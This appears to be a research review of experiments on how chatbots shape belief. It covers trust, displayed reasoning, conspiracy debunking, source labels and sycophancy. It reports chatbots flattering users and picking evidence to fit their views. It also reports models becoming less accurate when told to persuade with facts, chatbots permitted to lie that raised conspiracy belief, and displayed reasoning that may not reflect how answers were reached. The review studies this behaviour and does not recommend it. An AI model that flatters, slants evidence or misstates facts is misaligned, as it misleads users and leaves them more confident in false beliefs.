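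It does show that a trust questionnaire can miss an effect. A researcher who had asked these investors only how much they trusted the chatbot, or how accurate it was, would have concluded that personalisation made no difference. Similarly, in the hotel experiment, highlighting the influential words made people more likely to switch to correct advice, but their average trust was 4.40 out of 7 with highlighting and 4.45 without.

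Questionnaires can give some idea of who is likely to rely on an AI. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who said they relied on an AI system more did follow its advice more often, with a correlation of 0.43, but self-reported reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation between people. The same study found that people who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to report less reliance on the system. Researchers need to record people's answers before and after the advice to find out whether a new design makes people rely on the AI more. They also need questions with known answers to find out whether people rely on it well.

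### Visible reasoning

Many chatbots now display some of their *chain of thought*, the text they generate before the final answer. Generating this text often makes the answer more accurate, but the text does not always accurately show how the model reached that answer. Users may also see only a summary or a label such as "analysing". In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, published in November 2026, Oliver Lack and colleagues argue that displaying chain of thought encourages people to defer to chatbots for bad reasons.

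Lack and colleagues argue that a chatbot's displayed reasoning resembles a person working through a problem, with phrases about weighing evidence or revising an assumption. This makes it natural to treat the chatbot as a thinker. That alone doesn't make people defer to it, but they do defer if they also believe it thinks better than they do. Two beliefs combine in this process: an old assumption that machines are precise and objective, which psychologists call the *machine heuristic*, and the impression of humanlike understanding that the displayed reasoning gives. People may then commit a *fallacy of composition*, inferring from good performance on one task that the system is competent at others. For example, a person who has watched a chatbot reason through a tax question might trust it about a drug interaction on that basis alone.

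Lack and colleagues base their argument on existing studies, not a new experiment, and most of those studies concern explanations other than a visible chain of thought. In one, clinicians saw explanations that contradicted known medical facts, and some said "the model must know something I don't". In experiments on diagnosing skin conditions, explanations, including some written by language models, made laypeople more inclined to follow the AI uncritically, while experienced doctors were better at resisting its wrong advice. Lack and colleagues also cite evidence that some explanations make people more likely to follow wrong recommendations. These findings make their account plausible, especially for laypeople, but do not isolate the effect of a visible chain of thought.

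Lack and colleagues conclude that developers should actively discourage asking models to give users reasons for their answers. They want people to rely instead on well-designed studies of whether a system improves results, much as doctors prescribe drugs that work without knowing exactly how. They are right that such studies are better evidence of reliability than a chatbot's explanation of its own answers. But even if the displayed steps are an imperfect record of what the model did, they can still show the man that he left something out, such as his earlier reaction to a similar drug.

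He will notice the omission only if he reads the steps critically, and people may be least likely to do that when they like the answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites evidence that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can reduce scrutiny of its reasoning. Researchers could test the argument by comparing both rates when people get the same right and wrong answers with and without visible steps. If Lack and colleagues are right, the steps should lower the self-reliance rate, particularly among people who know little about the subject.

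## Do chatbots change minds through evidence or through perceived authority?

The man with the statin changed his mind after reading several paragraphs from a chatbot. If the reasons convinced him, an anonymous leaflet with the same wording would have worked just as well. But if he was persuaded because he saw the chatbot as an authority, a single sentence telling him to take the drug might have been enough.

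Someone persuaded by a chatbot's reasons has just practised being open to counterargument, and can weigh a friend's reasons in the same way. If he instead deferred to the chatbot as an authority, he may dismiss a friend's good argument because it comes from a friend.

Researchers can separate the effect of evidence from that of perceived authority by removing the chatbot's arguments, or by changing who people think is making them. Much of this work builds on one experiment about conspiracy theories.

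### The 2024 experiment

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. Some then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against that evidence, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic with it. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. Many psychologists had thought that such beliefs resist evidence because they meet psychological needs. The team suspected that earlier attempts to change them had failed because the counterevidence was too weak or too general.

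According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot's claims true and none false. But the participants mostly had to take its word for them, and the researchers had introduced it as a neutral AI. Some people may simply have deferred to it because it seemed impartial.

The effect looks solid, although the published figures needed correcting. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that Costello and colleagues had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Their corrected data, released in September 2026, cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190 and still show a fall in belief of about 20% that lasts two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy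 theories* that he and his students have reproduced the results in two experiments.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

*Just the Facts* reports two experiments by Costello and colleagues on why chatbots change minds, with 2,193 US adults in all. The first used GPT-4 and the second used GPT-5.2. Each new version of the conversation changed only one feature of the original.

| Experiment | Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (0–100 scale) |
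|---|---|---|
| First | Original | 10.9 |
| First | Participants know that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| First | Researchers present the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| First | AI has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| First | AI has instructions to be as brief as it can | 13.8 |
| First | AI has instructions to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |
| Second | Original | 14.6 |
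| Second | One message from the AI, with no conversation | 11.8 |
| Second | Conversation about an unrelated subject | 1.4 |

In the first experiment, only removing the facts and arguments made a detectable difference. In that version, the AI still told people their theory was false, but it used stories, analogies and appeals to feelings instead. In 91% of these conversations, its opening message acknowledged the emotions behind the belief and asked the participant to think about the people affected, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

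This is the closest the study comes to testing authority by itself. If people had been deferring to the AI's verdict, their beliefs should have shifted nearly as much without the facts. They shifted about a third as much, and some of that may be drift, since the second experiment's control group also shifted by 1.4 points. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, found something similar among 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. Conversations that answered their specific claims lowered their confidence more than simply telling them the claim was incorrect.

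People also did not need much of a relationship with the AI to be persuaded. When asked to be brief, it cut its side of the conversation from 1,226 words to 588, mostly by dropping the friendly remarks and keeping the evidence. A single message kept an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found conversation 41% or 52% more persuasive than a fixed message, depending on the model. The fixed message therefore had 71% or 66% of the conversation's effect, which is well inside the range that Costello and colleagues give.

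### How much the ablations can show

The null results in the first experiment are weaker evidence than they look, because each comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 or 7 points, more than half of the original effect. If telling people about the AI's aim had removed a quarter of the effect, the experiment would probably have missed it. Costello and colleagues conclude only that none of the other features is necessary for a large effect, and accept that some may contribute.

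As the team acknowledges, the facts-free version removed several things at once, including specific facts, citations and precise wording. These also make a speaker sound like an expert. A chatbot that answers a question about the collapse of a skyscraper with an analogy and some sympathy loses much of its authority along with its evidence. The whole fall from 10.9 points to 3.8 therefore can't be treated as evidence against the idea that people defer to the chatbot's perceived authority.

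The team's analysis of what the AI wrote is similarly ambiguous. Rebutting a participant's claims with evidence was associated with larger changes of belief, while rapport, storytelling and appeals to empathy were not. But citing credible sources and expert consensus was also associated with larger changes, and the two associations did not differ significantly in size. Citing expert consensus is an appeal to authority, though to the experts' authority rather than the chatbot's.

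Participants mostly credited the facts and logic, and far fewer mentioned that the AI was trustworthy or expert. This is some evidence that the arguments mattered more than the AI's perceived authority, but the researchers had asked what people found persuasive "about the AI's comments", so someone impressed by the AI itself might not have thought to say so.

If people were responding to reasons, one would expect those who believe in revising their views to have changed their minds the most. Costello and colleagues tested this with data from the first of the 2024 experiments. The debunking effect was about 3.7 points larger for each standard deviation increase in scores on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking. Participants answered the questionnaire after the conversation, but being persuaded probably did not raise their scores, because the control group's scores were nearly the same.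 However, in the team's Bayesian analysis, the data were almost as compatible with no relationship between the scores and the effect as with one.

Trust in AI had a clearer influence. Across three experiments with 2,594 people, the effect grew by about 2.1 points for every step on a seven-point trust scale. People whose trust was one standard deviation below average still moved by 10.7 points, so trust is not essential. Costello and colleagues say that trust may "modestly facilitate" the effect. This seems a slight understatement, because on their estimate someone who chose 6 on the scale would move about 8.5 points further than someone who chose 2. However, the experiments did not assign levels of trust, and people who trust AI may be easier to persuade for other reasons.

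### The same words under a different name

A more direct way to study authority is to keep the arguments the same and change the label on them. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had 955 people talk to GPT-4o about a belief that it then tried to debunk. They told some that it was an AI and others that it was an "expert". Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and belief in other claims that most experts reject fell by about 5. Neither the label nor a more humanlike tone made a significant difference.

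Not everyone in the expert group accepted the label. While 45% clearly wrote about their partner as a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. The team found no sign that these doubts explained the result.

Boissin and colleagues conclude that the persuasion does not depend on the messenger being an AI. That seems right, but people may still have been deferring to authority. The messenger was labeled as either an AI or an expert, and people who deferred equally to both would have produced the same result. Ruling out deference would require a comparison with a speaker whom nobody would defer to.

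*Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) describes an experiment in which all participants talked to GPT-4o about a false or unsupported political belief, but some thought they were talking to a human expert, some to ChatGPT and some to a layperson. The conversations reduced certainty in every group, and 29% of participants switched to the more accurate position. Believing that the speaker was a human expert increased the change, while believing that it was ChatGPT did not. So perceived human expertise made the same model's arguments more persuasive.

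A newer experiment found that labelling a chatbot as an AI can make it less persuasive. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, note that the most common topic in the 2024 experiment was the assassination of John F. Kennedy, which matters little to most people's lives, so they chose COVID-19 conspiracy theories instead. After screening, their sample was 554 people in the United States and Britain with negative attitudes to the vaccine. Claude Sonnet 4 argued with them, labelled as either an AI or a person. Confidence in the theories fell by 7 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 among those who thought they were talking to a person.

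The supposed person was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, none of them an authority on viruses. Being seen as more neutral seems to have helped the "human". People also found the AI more threatening to their freedom to decide. The size of the gap is uncertain because Ballot and colleagues dropped 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have left the more credulous ones in that group. The AI group had no matching exclusion.

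In *How AI sources can increase openness to opposing views* (2025), Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek found that people were more receptive to a message against their own position on a policy when they thought an AI, rather than a person, had written it. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, describes their four experiments, in which everyone read the same words. In the third experiment, participants who thought an AI had written the message were also more willing to share the arguments and look for more, and in the fourth they felt less hostile towards the other side. Participants saw AI as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them.

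Both findings could be right. Lu and colleagues gave people a fixed message to read, whereas Ballot and colleagues put them through three rounds with something plainly trying to change their minds. People may stop believing that an AI has no agenda when it is openly trying to persuade them. The teams also measured different outcomes, one willingness to listen and the other change in belief.

Openness requires more than a willingness to listen. How far people change their minds should depend on the strength of the argument, which a label does not affect. Tormala says the results hold whether or not the information is accurate. By contrast, *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* reports an experiment with 3,231 people in Britain and the United States in which counterarguments based on evidence left people more open to other views than emotional ones did. Whether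 the opponent belonged to their own party made no significant difference.

### Warning people about the source

If people respond only to arguments, a warning that a chatbot is biased should not change how much it persuades them. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested this with 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control works as its supporters claim or that tax cuts pay for themselves. They instructed GPT-4.1 to argue for the economists' view while remaining truthful. Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the party they opposed. A stronger version of the warning also included a picture of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

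The stronger warning cut the average change of belief by 28%. Among people who had firmly held the mistaken view, 34% of those given no warning gave it up completely, compared with 22% of those given the stronger warning. People who got the stronger warning still paid attention, and they wrote more and argued back more.

A warning of this kind is undermining evidence and has no bearing on whether tax cuts pay for themselves, so part of the chatbot's influence must have come from its perceived authority. Some of the other 72% may also have come from authority, because a short message and a photograph probably reduced people's trust without eliminating it. A more convincing warning might have cut the effect further.

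The result is also compatible with the null findings in *Just the Facts*. A 28% cut in a 10.9-point effect is about 3 points, roughly half the smallest difference that the *Just the Facts* experiment could reliably detect.

### More facts, less accuracy

The evidence so far mostly suggests that a message's content persuades people more than its source does, though the source adds a noticeable amount. Hackenburg and colleagues give reasons to doubt that people yield to good content, which makes this finding less reassuring. They had 19 language models argue for assigned positions on 707 British political issues, in three experiments with 76,977 people. Models told to be as persuasive as they could moved people by 8.3 percentage points, and models also told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Instructions to use moral appeals or "deep canvassing", a technique in which the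 persuader draws out people's own experiences, worked less well than the basic instruction.

The team counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But models that made more claims also got more of them wrong. Instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts raised the number of claims from fewer than 10 to more than 25 and lowered the share that were accurate from 78% to 62%. At exactly 10 and 25 claims, the number of accurate claims would rise from about 8 to 15 or 16, and the number of inaccurate ones from about 2 to 9 or 10.

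These models are old now, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. The more lasting concern is that the denser conversations persuaded users more, despite containing more errors.

Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that falsehoods persuade better than truths. When they told one model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. After controlling for the total number of claims, they found no sign that more false claims helped. People seem to have responded to the amount of apparent evidence, with little ability to tell which parts were sound. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots allowed to lie could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it, though later corrections reversed the rise.

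Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong, as McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. This finding is about trust in the answer, not changes in belief, so it is compatible with the result that rapport did little to shift conspiracy beliefs.

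### Is yielding to unchecked facts a kind of deference?

Chatbots can change minds through evidence and perceived authority at the same time. When users cannot check a fact, its value as evidence depends on how reliable its source is.

Suppose someone is 80% confident in a conspiracy theory, which is odds of 4 to 1. A chatbot cites a document that would have a 50% chance of existing if the theory were false, but only a 5% chance if it were true. If they could see the document, their odds should fall to 4 to 10, or about 29%. If they have only the chatbot's word, they also have to consider how often it would invent such a document when there was none.

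| How often the chatbot would invent the document | Chance of hearing about it if the theory is true | Chance of hearing about it if the theory is false | Confidence in the theory afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 5% | 50% | 29% |
| One time in five | 24% | 60% | 62% |
| Always | 100% | 100% | 80% |

The document is the same in every row, but his confidence should end up anywhere between 29% and 80% depending on the source. On this account, both evidence and trust should matter, which is roughly what the experiments found. The effect mostly disappeared when the AI offered no facts, and it shrank when people trusted the AI less.

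A trusted source's bare verdict should also be persuasive, so it is unclear why people who accepted a dozen specific facts on the AI's word were hardly moved by its assertion that the theory was false. Perhaps they had heard that verdict many times before but never the details. Or they may feel that a source that gives details is taking a risk, because someone could check them and find errors. That reasoning is sensible when people are likely to check, but it gives little protection against a chatbot that produces 25 claims in a few minutes for a user who checks none of them.

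A believer who changes his mind because of a chatbot's facts decides for himself what they show about the conspiracy theory, but he defers to the chatbot on each fact he accepts without checking. How much he defers therefore depends on what the chatbot tells him. In *Just the Facts*, the chatbot argued that faking the moon landing would have required thousands of people to keep a secret for over 50 years, which a reader can judge by thinking about it. It also said that the flag on the moon had a horizontal rod to hold it out, which a reader has to look up or take on trust.

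In both experiments, the chatbot made more specific empirical claims than logical inferences. In the first, 47% of its claims were specific empirical claims and 4% were logical inferences. In the second, which used a newer model, the figures were 37% and 16%.

So people in a conversation like this do practice openness to counterargument, because they let facts count against something they believe, but they get little practice in checking whether those facts are true. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports that such conversations reduced people's belief in misinformation but did not lastingly improve their ability to spot it.

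Deferring to a chatbot about facts can still be reasonable. Almost all of the chatbot's claims in the 2024 experiment were true, and participants with good reason to believe that would have been right to accept them. Anyone who accepted the claims without such a reason was deferring without justification, however carefully they then weighed what the claims implied.

The man with the statin can weigh his friend's trial the same way he weighed the chatbot's. But if the friend shows him that the chatbot invents studies, he should go back through its answer, set aside whatever he accepted only on its word, and keep the points he could judge for himself, such as the reminder that his uncle is only one patient. By the next evening, he may not remember which points he took on trust and which he judged for himself.

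## What does a chatbot's agreement or disagreement do to users' certainty?

In most of those experiments, researchers told a chatbot to argue against people's beliefs. A default chatbot is more likely to take the user's side. If it had sided with the man with the statin while he was still inclined to refuse the drug, he might have read several accurate paragraphs about muscle pain and small benefits and felt surer that he was right. Whether those facts brought him closer to the truth would depend on how the chatbot had picked them.

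### Examples picked to fit a guess

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain how agreement can make people more certain without making them better informed. A user might tell a chatbot her hypothesis and ask for evidence. If the chatbot ignores the hypothesis and draws examples at random from the world, she will get closer to the truth as the examples add up. If it picks examples that fit the hypothesis, and she takes them for a random sample, she will grow more confident in the hypothesis whether or not it is true. This can happen even if she is not vain or biased and is mistaken only about how the chatbot chose the examples.

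Batista and Griffiths tested this with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. In this version the rule was that all three numbers are even, but a natural guess is that they go up in twos.

Suppose a participant thinks two rules are equally likely: any three even numbers, or three even numbers going up in twos. If the numbers go no higher than 20 and may repeat, 1,000 sequences fit the first rule and only eight fit the second. A random sequence of even numbers would rule out the narrower guess 99.2% of the time. But suppose the chatbot shows her 8-10-12 because she said "going up in twos". If she thinks it chose at random from the sequences that fit the rule, she will give 8-10-12 a 1 in 8 chance of appearing under the narrow rule and a 1 in 1,000 chance under the broad one. Her odds will go from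 even to 125 to 1 in favour of the narrow rule, which is wrong. They should have stayed even, because the chatbot would have shown her a sequence like that under either rule.

Batista and Griffiths also prove that a chatbot of this kind does not, on average, move people towards any particular hypothesis. Suppose 100 people each give rule A a 60% chance and rule B a 40% chance, and about 60 of them state A as their guess while about 40 state B. About 60 will end up nearly certain of A and about 40 nearly certain of B, but the average belief in A will still be 60%.

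In the experiment, 557 people played three rounds with GPT-5.1. In each round they saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right.

| How the chatbot chose the sequences | Participants who found the rule | Change in confidence from first to third round |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Instructed to contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
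| Instructed to fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default chatbot, with no instruction about sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The difference between the default chatbot and the random sequences is large and clear. People with the default chatbot found the rule about a fifth as often as people given random sequences, yet finished more confident than they began. The claim that the default chatbot was equivalent to one instructed to confirm is weaker, because Batista and Griffiths would have counted any difference in discovery rates below 11.9 percentage points as equivalent. That margin is twice the default group's discovery rate.

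Contradicting people's guesses also seems to have helped much less than showing them random sequences. One reason may be that a contradiction can lead people to another wrong rule. The sequence 2-8-14 rules out "going up in twos", but a participant might then guess "going up by equal steps". A fifth group used a chatbot that was told to praise their thinking but not told which sequences to show, and 11.8% of them found the rule, which is no worse than with the default chatbot. The low discovery rates are therefore probably due more to the choice of examples than to flattery.

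The puzzle was unlike much of ordinary life because participants didn't care about the answer and the chatbot was their only source of examples. The experiment also had no group that worked without a chatbot, so the 5.4 points cannot show that people became surer than they would have alone.

### A model of delusional spirals

Some people have come out of long chatbot conversations with plainly false beliefs. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, became convinced within weeks that he was living in a false universe. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* that a group called the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases. They wanted to know whether sycophancy could cause such beliefs in a perfectly rational person, so they built a mathematical model of one.

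The model concerns a single question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe, and assumes that they are. The user starts at 50%. Each round then has four steps:

1. She voices one of the two views, with a probability equal to her confidence in it.
2. The chatbot receives two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. It reports one of them. In some proportion of rounds it is sycophantic and gives whatever answer best supports the view she has just voiced, inventing it if necessary. In the other rounds it picks at random and reports truthfully.
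4. She updates her confidence by the rules of probability, on the assumption that the chatbot is always impartial.

With these numbers, each answer multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5. Once she has heard 12 more misleading answers than accurate ones, she is more than 99% confident in the false view, which Chandra and colleagues call a catastrophic spiral. They simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot. They occurred in half the conversations with a chatbot that was always sycophantic, because nothing true reached the user and her first remark decided the outcome. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in one round out of ten raised the rate detectably. Claims invented at random caused fewer spirals than claims invented to match the user's opinion.

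Preventing the chatbot from saying anything false reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because true facts can still mislead. In 100 rounds of the model, both pieces of evidence will be misleading in 16, both will point to the truth in 36, and there will be one of each in 48. Suppose the chatbot always picks the true fact that best suits the user. If she has just voiced the false view, it reports a misleading fact in the 64 rounds that have at least one. If she has voiced the true view, it does so only in the 16 rounds where both are misleading. A user at 50% still hears mostly facts that point to the truth. But once she is more than about 71% confident in the false view, she voices it so often that most of the facts she hears are misleading, and her confidence tends to rise further.

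Chandra and colleagues then made the user suspect that the chatbot might be sycophantic. The user estimated how sycophantic it was as the conversation went on and discounted its answers accordingly. Spirals became much rarer, but when the true rate of sycophancy was between 10% and 50%, they were still more frequent than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the user detected the sycophancy. A sycophantic chatbot that could only select true facts was harder to detect, and it misled the user more often than one that made things up.

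The title's claim about ideal reasoners is correct, but the size of the effect depends heavily on what the reasoner assumes about the chatbot. The user who spirals up to half the time reasons correctly from a false belief that the chatbot is impartial. A user whose assumptions about chatbots are right can only rarely become 99% sure of something false, because about 99% of the claims she holds with that confidence should be true. If she starts at 50%, this can happen in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over all the degrees of sycophancy she thinks possible. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that some of the remaining increases are small but reply that small rates matter when a billion people use chatbots.

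A more important limit is that the user in the model never hears from another person or reads a web page. The model therefore fits someone who has withdrawn into conversation with a chatbot much better than someone who asks it an occasional question.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages. One told a user that an idea was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". The chatbots also sometimes dismissed counterevidence. But these logs come from people who had already spiralled into delusion, and many others may have received the same flattery without harm. Torres came to suspect that his chatbot was sycophantic but kept talking to it.

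### Agreement about politics

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political attitudes, with 3,285 participants in all. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it before and after a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group talked to a chatbot instructed to validate their views, another to one instructed to question them, and a third to the default chatbot. A control group chatted about owning dogs and cats.

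*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the agreeable chatbot raised the extremity of people's attitudes by 2.68 percentage points and their certainty by 4.04, while the disagreeable one lowered extremity by 2.28 points. These changes are small, but they followed a single brief conversation on a subject most Americans have heard argued many times. The researchers predicted that the default chatbot would also increase extremity, but it did not do so significantly.

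The second experiment extended the design to abortion, immigration and healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people, separated the effect of an agreeable chatbot's facts from the effect of its validation. Chatbots took either the user's side or the opposite side, with or without facts. People who heard agreement ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who heard disagreement, but only when the chatbots gave facts. Validation made the conversations more enjoyable but did not make attitudes more extreme.

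This fits what happened with the number puzzle, where the choice of examples seemed to matter more than praise. It also means an answer can mislead people without flattering them. Participants saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, so many of them would have had no reason to discount the facts that supported their own side.

### Agreement about quarrels

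In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a more personal kind of certainty. They first found that, on questions asking for advice, 11 models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

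Three experiments with 2,405 people followed. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Participants rated how far they were in the right on a seven-point scale. Those who got approval rated themselves higher than those who got disapproval, by about 2.1 and 1.6 points in the imagined disputes and 1.0 point in their own. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.3, 1.0 and 0.5 points. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who got disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got approval.

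The effect was smaller for real quarrels, as one would expect if people were responding to information. Someone who reads a few lines about a stranger's dispute has little to go on except the chatbot's reply, while someone who was there also has memories of it, which eight rounds with a chatbot can't replace.

None of this shows that approval made people more certain than they had been. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral group, because people often took neutral replies as approval. The whole difference could in principle come from the disapproving chatbot lowering people's confidence. The experiments by Rathje and colleagues suggest how much the lack of a neutral group matters. If they had compared only their agreeable and disagreeable chatbots, they would have found a gap in extremity of almost 5 points, and a reader might have attributed all of it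 to sycophancy.

Replies convinced participants equally whether they were told the reply came from a person or an AI, although they trusted the AI less. The replies had a stronger effect on participants who thought their adviser was objective. Cheng and colleagues also found that approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may be the most important evidence in a quarrel.

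### When a sycophant disagrees

If a chatbot agrees with nearly everything, its agreement is weak evidence but its disagreement is strong evidence. The chatbot described earlier, whose agreement should raise a user's confidence only from 50% to about 58%, disagrees with 5% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Its disagreement is therefore six times as likely if the claim is false, and should lower the user's confidence from 50% to about 14%.

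Atamer, Pinto and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern among 482 people. Agreement from an AI raised their confidence, but disagreement did not lower it. If people generally respond like this, even a chatbot that agreed and disagreed equally often would leave them more confident on average. But the pattern can't hold everywhere, because the disagreeable chatbots in the political experiments did lower people's certainty. Those chatbots did more than disagree, since they had instructions to question users' beliefs and open them up to other perspectives.

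### Opposite-leaning people who end up closer together

The strongest evidence against the worry about sycophancy comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). The study used 30 decision problems from earlier economics research, to avoid suspicion that the tasks were chosen to suit the result. Participants estimated a tax bill, forecast share prices, divided $3 with a stranger, or rated a policy that would raise incomes by $5,000 and cause 10% inflation. Most of the choices involved real money.

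Each of 1,510 Americans did ten of the tasks. For each one, they read the problem, said which way they were leaning, and then either decided at once or first talked with a chatbot for a few minutes. The *baseline* chatbot had a prompt that imitated consumer products such as ChatGPT. A second chatbot had the same prompt plus an instruction to help participants feel confident in that leaning. Half the conversations ran on GPT-4o and half on GPT-5.2.

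The baseline chatbot was sycophantic. It gave 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it, and it tended to agree with and flatter participants in all 30 tasks. If participants took its responses at face value, those who leaned opposite ways should have moved further apart in their views.

Without a chatbot, the two groups' choices differed by 1.03 standard deviations on average. After a conversation with the baseline chatbot, the gap was 0.22 standard deviations smaller, a reduction of about a fifth, and both groups moved by roughly the same amount. The estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, and in ten of these the effect was at least marginally significant. Only one task, pricing two bags of coffee, showed a marginally significant effect in the other direction.

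Most researchers would not have predicted this. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts, mainly in economics, psychology and computer science, and asked what would happen if the chatbot was sycophantic. Among the experts, 82.3% expected people to move apart, and only 10.0% expected them to move together by as much as they did. The survey had just drawn the experts' attention to sycophancy, which probably made some of them more pessimistic, but their predictions were still far off.

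The headline estimate of convergence is probably somewhat too large. Three of the tasks offered only two options. If nearly everyone who leans towards "yes" already chooses "yes", random changes of mind can only move them towards "no", so a chatbot that merely confused people would seem to make their answers converge. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in those tasks with ratings of how certain people were that one option was best, the estimated convergence fell from about 0.21 to 0.13 standard deviations. Confusion can't explain the remaining convergence, though, because people became more accurate on problems with a right answer, by 0.12 standard deviations.

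With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the arguments favoured the participant's leaning, up from 62%, and the convergence almost disappeared. The extra sycophancy pushed people apart only enough to cancel the benefit of the conversation, leaving the gap between the two groups about the same as with no chatbot.

Conlon and Schwardmann found that after talking to the baseline chatbot, people were more confident that they had made the best decision, but no surer of their first inclinations. Their confidence in their decisions rose both on problems with a right answer and on matters of taste. But when asked how sure they were that the best choice lay on one side of a threshold, the two groups moved no further apart. Without this second measure, the study would have seemed to show harm, as others had.

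### Why slanted advice can still help

Conlon and Schwardmann think that people learned something from the chatbot and allowed for its slant. A user may know, for example, that a chatbot usually gives eight arguments for his side to every five against. He then learns nothing from the proportion if he gets eight and five, but if he gets five and five, he learns that his case is weaker than most. A user who knows the size of a constant slant can correct for it completely, so it does him no harm. The informed user in the model by Chandra and colleagues was worse off because she had to work out the slant while relying on the answers.

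This account has some support. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than people who used it less, as they should if experience teaches users how much to discount it. But frequent users would also converge more if they simply paid more attention to what chatbots told them. There is better evidence that information mattered. Choices converged more in conversations where the chatbot stated more objective facts and gave a larger share of opposing arguments. Convergence was unrelated to how long people chatted or how many questions the chatbot asked, so extra time to think does not seem to explain it. Opposing arguments did not have more effect than supporting ones. These are correlations within the experiment, and Conlon and Schwardmann present them as suggestive.

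Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the leading products of September 2026. All of them gave more supporting than opposing arguments, but almost three quarters were less sycophantic than the baseline chatbot. Sycophancy had shown no significant trend since 2024.

### Comparing chatbots with organised debate

Conlon and Schwardmann could count convergence as good news partly because their problems had right answers and accuracy improved, but political questions rarely have right answers to check against. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose comparing a chatbot's influence with that of a *deliberative poll*. In such a poll, a representative sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material, discusses policies in small groups and questions competing experts. Organisers record their opinions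 before and after. If people who talk to a chatbot change their minds in the same direction as people who take part in the poll, the chatbot's influence is at least not obviously bad.

Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models, either about policy proposals from four earlier polls or, in a control group, about travel. The 65 proposals covered subjects from taxes to the behaviour of chatbots. The models had no instruction to persuade. On average, opinions tended to shift in the same direction as they had in the polls. This association was significant for both the political proposals and those about AI, but did not appear in the control group.

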